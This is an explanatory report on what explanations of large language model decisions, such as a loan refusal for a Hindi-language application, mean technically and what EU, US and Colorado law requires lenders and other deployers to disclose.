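# Explainability requirements for large language models in high-stakes and multilingual use

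## What is an explanation of a language model's output, and who needs one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that answers a prompt, such as a question or a file with instructions, by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use these models to read files about people and recommend what to do about them, and a growing body of law entitles those people to an explanation. Explainability usually means that someone can give an understandable account of why the system produced its output. But "explanation" covers several different kinds of account, and an organisation can give one of them in full without answering the person's question.

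One case illustrates most of the difficulties. A loan applicant writes the application in Hindi. The lender's language model processes it and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer who reads English but no Hindi sees the recommendation with a short English summary, agrees with it and signs. The applicant asks why. The company that developed the model and sold it to the lender is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person.

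Although the case is invented, its elements are common. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of US mortgage lenders used some kind of AI in 2024, and that 63% of those relied on other companies' tools for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in India, the person receiving the explanation may read it in a second language on a basic phone.

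### How a model turns a prompt into text

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token and a rare one several. The program then replaces each token with a list of numbers and puts these lists through a long series of multiplications and additions. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights during training, adjusting them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training adjust them further to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answer the provider wants.

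The calculation produces one score for each token the model could write next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reduced a mortgage decision to a single such step. It blocked every token except "A" for approval and "B" for denial and read the decision from their two scores. If those scores are a and b, the probability of denial is 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a)/T)), where T, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the draw. If the score for denial is 0.4 higher, the model denies the loan with a probability of about 60% at a temperature of 1, so ten submissions of the same application would average six denials and four approvals. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is 69%. At zero,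 the program always takes the token with the higher score, so the answer should always be denial.

In practice, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same text twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because of changes in server traffic. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. With rewritten software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

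Such differences are often trivial. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) ran 500 question-text pairs 50 times each. The wording varied about 1% to 7% of the time and the meaning less than 1%. That is reassuring for a lender about most files but less so about borderline ones, because the rounding matters in near-ties. Other causes are invisible to the deployer. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces changes in output to the current date, which a service may insert in the hidden instructions that precede the user's text.

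The model would be hard to explain even without this randomness. A lender with a traditional scorecard can print the line that produced a refusal: repayments above 40% of income, deduct 30 points, total below the threshold. An LLM contains no such line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model learns its problem-solving strategies in training, and that these are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, where its developers cannot read them. Researchers have since found considerable structure inside these networks. Yet a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire judged in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that the field had made little progress on how the weights carry out their computations. The paper introduces a method for splitting a model's weights into small working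 parts.

Even if the lender writes its lending policy into the prompt and points to that, the policy is just more text for the model to process, and nothing forces the output to follow it. In a similar test, Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications, each in two versions with identical personal finances. One version used data from the actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the other used data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with similar incomes. One of their prompts stated that the neighbourhood's make-up must not influence the decision or the reasons. Instructions against bias did not consistently shrink the gap in refusals between the two versions, and under some conditions they widened it.

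### Four different explanations

The applicant's "why?" could get four kinds of answer.

The lender could describe how its system works in general: which data goes in, what the model does with it, and what the lender uses the result for. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes this account of "system functionality" from an account of a specific decision, and observes that only the general account can exist before a decision is made. The paper allows an exception when a model is simple and the lender discloses it in full, because a reader can then work out in advance why it would refuse a given person. This is possible with the scorecard, but even a complete and honest general description of an LLM does not explain an individual refusal.

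An explanation of the output has to show why the model recommended refusing this application. It can differ sharply from an explanation of how the model behaves in general. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit model in which income carries half the weight across all cases, but credit history decided the outcome for one applicant.

The organisation's decision also needs explaining, because the officer signed it after the model made a recommendation. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that where a person plays a meaningful part, the organisation must also make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. In the Hindi case, a truthful account might be that the officer read two lines of English, saw nothing odd and moved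 on to the next file, which no analysis of the model could reveal.

Whether the decision was justified is another question. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what supports it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of neural activity. Górski holds that a bank owes its customers the same kind of explanation, because they cannot act on weights and formulas.

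He is right about the weights and formulas, but a competent writer can produce a justification that has little to do with how the decision was made. If the model marked the applicant down for writing in Hindi, and the applicant's debts are also high, the lender can write a faultless letter about the debts. Only an account of how the model produced its output would expose the problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sorts explanations somewhat differently, into factual, normative, actionable and institutional ones, but reaches the compatible conclusion that supplying one kind does not supply the others, and that a score for how much each input contributed is not a legal or ethical justification.

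### Who needs which

The applicant needs enough information to contest the refusal or to do better next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out three aims for explanations to people in this position: to help them understand the decision, to give them grounds for challenging it, and to show them what would have to change for a different result. A true reason can help the applicant understand the refusal without showing them what would have to change.

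*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied refusals that were determined by fixed rules and explained by an LLM. In one test case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. The model mentions only the assets, so the family could bring them under the limit, reapply, and be refused again because of the home. Across 20 models, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full for a refusal that had several. In 37% of these cases, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited. The study could check explanations against known rules, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons behind a decision by a lender's LLM.

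The officer's task is to catch a bad recommendation before it becomes a decision. To do this, the officer needs to see the passages of the application that the recommendation rests on, in a language the officer reads, and needs enough time and authority to disagree. A fluent paragraph of reasons can make this harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong, and warns that such misplaced trust can lead people to rely too much on automated recommendations.

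As deployer, the lender has to monitor thousands of files, and many faults are visible only across many files. Agarwal and colleagues found the neighbourhood gap by comparing matched pairs; no single refusal letter could have revealed it. The lender in the Hindi case would want to know whether applications in Hindi are refused more often than comparable ones in English, whether the stated reasons differ, and whether either difference changed after the provider's last update.

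A regulator needs to reconstruct what happened without relying on the lender's account. An audit therefore depends on records of the model version, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, the settings, the original application, the output, and what the officer did with it. The lender must save the output when it is generated, because a rerun may not reproduce it. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explainability for language models, similarly distinguishes users, who want something intelligible and fair, from regulators, who require formal justification and auditability.

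How much of this is worth demanding depends on the stakes, which depend on how the model is used. The same LLM can draft the lender's newsletter and assess loan applications. UK law, as the ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, uses the term "significant decision" for one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and European law attaches its strictest duties to listed uses. Refusal of a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment is also serious in the everyday sense, especially when the person cannot easily reverse it or go elsewhere. The officer's signature may change which legal rules apply, because some cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it does not lower the stakes for the applicant. Where the consequences are grave, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that a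 slightly less accurate model may be better if people can understand it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who receive an explanation of a model's output need it to be accurate about the model, but a convincing explanation may be inaccurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output.

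Suppose the lender's engineers rerun the Hindi application, changing one detail at a time. Halving the applicant's debts doesn't change the refusal, but changing the home district leads to an approval. The explanation "refused because the debts are too high" is then unfaithful, though plausible enough that any loan officer would accept it. The applicant most needs to hear the faithful explanation, "refused because of the district", but it is so implausible as a reason for a lending decision that the officer might take it for a software error.

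Something similar happened in the mortgage audit. One model refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York when it saw the real neighbourhood data and 34.0% when it saw the substitute. The models had to choose their reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders use, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history and collateral. None of these codes refers to the neighbourhood, so when changing the neighbourhood alone turned an approval into a refusal, the model had no code for the cause, except perhaps "other". The four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and a lender's system may well behave better, but a larger model limited to the same codes could still not cite the neighbourhood.

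Herrera adds truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts outside the model. The applicant might report savings of *dedh lakh* (one and a half lakh, or 150,000), and the model might process this as one lakh (100,000). The explanation "Refused because savings are only 100,000" would then be faithful, plausible to an officer who reads no Hindi, and false. It would still be useful to the applicant, because it shows which figure to dispute.

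The officer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only how plausible an explanation is, because a person who could tell what the model had done would not need the explanation. Better decisions by the user don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its answers. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem.

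Jacovi and Goldberg thought the worst case might be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful in a setting with legal consequences, such as a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also thought perfect faithfulness was practically unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must be wrong somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, and for a particular region of inputs. On that view, a lender that has checked its explanations only on English applications would still need to check them on Hindi ones.

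## What explanation does European law entitle a person to?

European Union (EU) law contains three separate rights to an explanation, each for a different set of decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, covers fully automated decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers credit checks that involve any automated processing. The AI Act of 2024 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those in the uses or products on which the Act imposes its strictest duties. A refused borrower might hold all three rights, while a refused job applicant might hold none that a court would enforce today.

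| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
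| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for the person | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |
| Who owes it | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | The creditor | The deployer |
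| What comes with it | Usually human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | A chance to give one's view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | No review of the decision |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | No mortgages, and few loans above €100,000 | Exceptions in other laws; no effect where EU law already provides the right |
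| Start | May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national law | 2 August 2026 on the wording, with serious doubts |

### How much automation each right requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person who asks about an automated decision covered by Article 22 is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It forbids them unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 12 requires the controller to answer concisely, intelligibly and in plain language, normally within one month.

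The word "solely" in Article 22 sets a strict test, but it can cover more decisions than it seems to. Suppose an employer has a model rank 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 files. A person chose the new employee, but nobody looked at the other 480 applications, so the decision on those applicants was arguably automated. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the information "at least" in Article 22 cases, so one could argue that some other profiling qualifies too.

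The credit directive avoids most of this difficulty because it requires an explanation whenever automated processing of personal data formed part of the lender's assessment. The lender owes one even if a loan officer studied the file, disagreed with half of the software's output and reached an independent view.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, argue that this includes any use of the output that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result. Their main reason is that lawmakers cannot have meant to enact a right that adds nothing to the GDPR. However, recital 171 in the Act's explanatory preamble describes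 a narrower group of decisions, those that rest mainly on the system's output, and a court could follow either reading.

Annex III lists uses such as hiring, university admission, public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and emergency patient triage. Article 86 excludes one listed group, the safety components of critical infrastructure. It also leaves out AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation of an emergency triage decision but not, under this article, of a diagnosis that relied on software regulated as a medical device.

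### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Many organisations buy a score or recommendation and leave the final decision to an employee. If the employee's involvement always took the case outside Article 22, organisations could easily avoid the GDPR right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

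A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

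SCHUFA claimed that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision, but the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. On that view, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the score itself as the decision.

The Court of Justice reached that result by applying the three conditions of Article 22. The word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. The calculation was automated profiling with no human step. Its effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is an automated decision. The agency must then give the person the information in Article 15(1)(h), and it may produce such scores only if an exception in Article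 22 applies.

The judgment makes the employee's actual reliance on the score more important than the employee's formal power to decide. But the Court accepted "almost all cases" from the German court as fact, and did not say whether 80% of cases would have been enough, or how to measure reliance when the software produces a paragraph of advice instead of a number.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must learn

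On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on what the explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment from the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, so telling her only the score would have made the refusal harder to understand.

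CK wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025). An Austrian court made a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic, or at least by failing to properly justify withholding it. The ruling did not settle what the company had to provide, so the Vienna court responsible for enforcing it asked the CJEU.

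According to the summary in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the controller used in the automated decision, and how. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, partly because the word "explanation" appears in recital 71 and not in Article 22. The Court has since found that right in Article 15.

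A controller does not satisfy this duty by handing over the algorithm, because a person cannot use it to understand or challenge the result. CDBF reports that the Court rejected both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step of the process as sufficient explanations. The controller has to find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria behind the decision. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* concludes that companies can often comply without revealing their trade secrets in full.

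A lender using an LLM therefore could not meet its duty by sending the applicant the model's weights. Sending the prompt would not be enough either, even if it contained the lending policy, because the model may not have followed that policy. The word "actually" is hard to apply to an LLM because it in effect requires a faithful explanation. The Court was considering a credit agency that could be expected to know its own formula, whereas neither the lender nor the provider of an LLM has an equivalent formula to summarise.

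The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can look for one by rerunning the model on altered applications, without reading its weights. The Court said this could be sufficient in a profiling case, but did not require it in every case. It also did not consider systems that may give different answers to the same application.

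Companies had also relied on trade secrecy to refuse requests outright. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A controller that wants to protect a secret must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can therefore limit the explanation but, as CDBF notes, cannot justify withholding it entirely.

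This procedure depends on the controller having the secret information. A lender that rents access to an LLM may hold only its own prompts and records, while the provider keeps the rest. The lender cannot give an authority information it does not have, so it would need a contract that obliges the provider to help.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, and there is still little national practice on what must be disclosed. In September 2025, the data-protection authority in Hamburg fined a financial company €492,000. The company had used automated decisions to refuse credit card applications from customers with good credit, and had not adequately answered when they asked for the reasons. The Berlin authority had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over a similar refusal. That bank had answered a customer's questions with general information about its scoring, without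 explaining why it considered that customer a bad risk. The answers in both cases fell well short of the standard, so the fines give little guidance on how precise an adequate answer has to be.

### The new right in consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the credit directive gives a borrower more than the GDPR does, and on easier terms. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. They can also give the lender their view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must therefore explain how much its software affected the decision, not just describe the software in general terms.

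The directive also limits what may count in the assessment, and the borrower can compare the explanation with these limits. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe the rules as they were to enter Austrian law. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. Lenders also may not discriminate against people legally resident in the EU on grounds that include language and place of residence. If an explanation shows that a model rated a borrower lower for writing in Hindi, the borrower has learned of a possible breach of law.

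The directive takes effect through national statutes, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. In a country that has missed the deadline, a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The new rules have applied for only about two weeks, so nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read "clear and comprehensible". Courts will probably draw on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, since the directive and the GDPR both refer to the logic involved in the processing.

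### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the EU postponed many of its requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

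Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amending regulation does not change it or give it a new date, and the list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95. On the plain wording, the right took effect on 2 August 2026.

Most commentators have not addressed whether the postponement applies to Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but this version predates the postponement. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that provisions outside the postponed group keep their existing dates, but it does not discuss Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns businesses against assuming a blanket extension and advises them to check each obligation separately. By contrast, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that the obligations of deployers of high-risk systems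 will apply from December 2027, without making an exception for explanations.

Article 86 is less useful than its plain wording suggests because it applies only to a "high-risk AI system", and the EU has postponed Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. Although Annex III is not part of Chapter III and clearly lists credit scoring, the list alone does not settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 also removes some listed systems from that category, for example when they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the postponement, thought that a system excluded in this way at the provider's level also falls outside Article 86. If that is right, it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers until Article 6 applies.

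The other, possibly more serious, problem is the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2). Under the amended text, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include deployers among "operators". Every credit-scoring system that a lender is using in December 2026 was in service before the Chapter III date for such systems, 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts all of them from Article 86 and everything else in the Act except the outright bans in Article 5.

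The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. Recital 39 describes it as a way to let manufacturers keep selling an existing product without redesigning or recertifying it, and explaining a decision to a refused applicant requires neither. But the text exempts operators from the whole regulation, and a deployer's lawyer would start with that point. The most defensible conclusion is that Article 86 formally applies, but a person relying on it alone would currently have a weak case. The CJEU has not ruled on either problem.

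The exemption could also last for years. It applies to a type and model of system, so the relevant date is when the first unit reached the market. A lender that buys a system in 2029 can benefit if the first copy went on sale in November 2027 and the design has stayed the same. That condition suits machinery better than LLMs, which providers may update several times a year. It is also unclear when an update would end the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is defined by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment, and older systems may never have had one.

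Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A benefits office therefore has less than four years to prepare, while a private lender may have no deadline if its system's design stays the same.

Even where Article 86 applies, people may not know that they can use it. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that this notice is often how a person would learn of the system. The notice duty is in Chapter III, so the EU has postponed it. Until it applies, someone who suspects that AI was involved would have to find out another way, such as through a request under the GDPR.

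### The proposal to change the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a larger package that would also amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The Commission's text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would give lenders a firmer basis for automating refusals. A separate change would let controllers reject access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect people who want an explanation mainly so that they can sue.

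None of this is law yet. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the remaining parts of the package are still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Until then, the GDPR applies as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

### The three rights in the lender's case

Suppose the lender with the Hindi application operates in an EU country that has put the credit directive into national law, and the applicant asked for an unsecured loan of €15,000 in December 2026. The applicant's simplest course is to rely on that law. Because the model processed the applicant's personal data as part of the credit assessment, the lender must provide an explanation and, on request, a review, whatever the officer did.

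Data-protection authorities have long held that a human step takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the person has both the competence and the authority to depart from the automated result, as Wendehorst and Dorffner explain. This weakens the case for the lender, which would argue that the officer's signature is enough. The officer may have had the authority, but an officer who cannot read Hindi and saw only a two-line English summary could not check the recommendation against the application, and so could hardly have reviewed the case.

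The question would be closer if the officer were better equipped. Wendehorst and Dorffner report a widespread view before SCHUFA that Article 22 did not apply if a human's role ensured a genuine check of the individual case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine. SCHUFA undermines that view where the automated output largely determines the result. The lender could reply that SCHUFA concerned an outside agency, and that there is no comparable gap in protection when one company both runs the model and makes the decision. That distinction is fair, but the Court's reasoning about the determining role of the score does not depend on who calculates it. If officers overturn almost none of the model's refusals, a court could well treat the recommendation itself as the decision. Officers might also rarely disagree because the model is usually right, so the time they spend on each file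 and the documents they can read would be relevant evidence too.

If Article 22 applies, the lender could automate the refusal only under one of the article's exceptions, and it must explain which of the applicant's data the model used and how. A letter that cites high debts would not meet that standard if the applicant's home district affected the decision and the debts did not. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the applicant can use Article 15 to request the personal data the lender holds, which would very likely include the English summary the officer saw. Comparing that summary with the original application might reveal a mistranslated figure, which an explanation of the model's logic would not mention.

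Article 86 would add little for this applicant even if its start date were certain, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. It would matter more if the same company had used the model to reject the applicant for a job. The credit directive would not apply, and the applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR would depend on how much the recruiter had contributed to the decision. If the recruiter had read the application carefully and given the model's advice some weight, Article 22 would probably not apply, and the applicant would have only Article 86.

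## What must be explained under the law of other countries?

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies regardless of how much of the decision was automated, so a lender must give reasons whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a scorecard or an LLM. The lender keeps this duty even if it bought the model from another company.

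### The US adverse action notice

The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons and to include the principal ones. A lender does not meet that standard by citing internal policy or by stating only that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

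A lender's notice can be "specific" without explaining how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant who reads "income" and "length of residence" knows which entries to check for errors, but not how much more income would have been enough. The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested in Dun & Bradstreet Austria would give that figure.

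The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The notice must be faithful even when the true reason seems implausible, so the lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the home district was a principal reason for refusing the Hindi application, the lender must say so in the notice.

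Under the commentary, a lender using a scorecard can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the applicant received 20 points for income, 10 for length of employment and 40 for credit history, and the averages were 35, 22 and 45. The shortfalls are 15, 12 and 5, so income and length of employment are the top two reasons. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but an LLM assigns no points to factors, so a lender using one has no points to compare.

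The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender in that position therefore could not lawfully use the algorithm. CFPB (2023) also told lenders not to rely on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons when the listed reasons were inaccurate or too general. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

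Lenders can no longer treat these circulars as current guidance. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, mentions several withdrawn items on AI and adverse action notices, which suggests that the 2023 circular was withdrawn at the same time. CFPB (2025) justified the withdrawal on the general ground that agencies should impose binding duties on the public through regulations, not guidance.

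Lenders must still give specific reasons because the duty comes from ECOA, not the circulars. Separately, under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders should not tick the closest reason on the form when it is not the real one. A lender that relied on the standard codes from Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit, which omit the neighbourhood, would break the rule whenever the neighbourhood was a principal reason. Lenders and applicants have lost an express federal statement that complexity is no excuse, and some expectation that the CFPB would act on it. Applicants can still sue under ECOA.

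### Colorado's replacement law

ECOA covers only credit. In 2024 Colorado passed the first US state law on AI in important decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and education (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The state delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

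A lawsuit by the AI company xAI leaves some doubt about that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the new law. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was already suspended, though xAI had sued over the earlier law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date, and deployers would be unwise to plan for a later one.

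The act applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. It applies even if a human signs off on the decision. But the act exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. If the lender's model had only translated the Hindi application and the officer had decided alone, the applicant would have no rights under this law, even if a mistranslated figure had caused the refusal. Because the model also recommended refusing the loan, the act would apply.

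The deployer then has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must explain how the person can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons for the decision.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the principal reasons for a decision specifically and accurately. "Credit score and length of employment" would be enough, so the standard resembles that of Regulation B. The draft would require more when the reason was an inference or a score. An employer that rejected someone because a system had inferred their social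 class from their address and job history would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. A landlord that relied on a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to disclose the number. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law.

These rules are not yet settled. The Colorado Attorney General's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. At the hearing, EPIC, a privacy group, pressed for stronger rules. Business groups want weaker ones and object in particular to a presumption in the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) explains that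 the draft presumes a system influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and only the deployer is likely to have that evidence.

The act requires developers to supply the information that deployers reasonably need for their disclosures, and the August draft says developers should include, where appropriate, instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply those factors. But a developer's duties cover only systems that it marketed, configured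 or licensed for such decisions. A lender that builds its own screening tool on a general-purpose LLM may therefore have to explain the output without documents from the LLM's provider.

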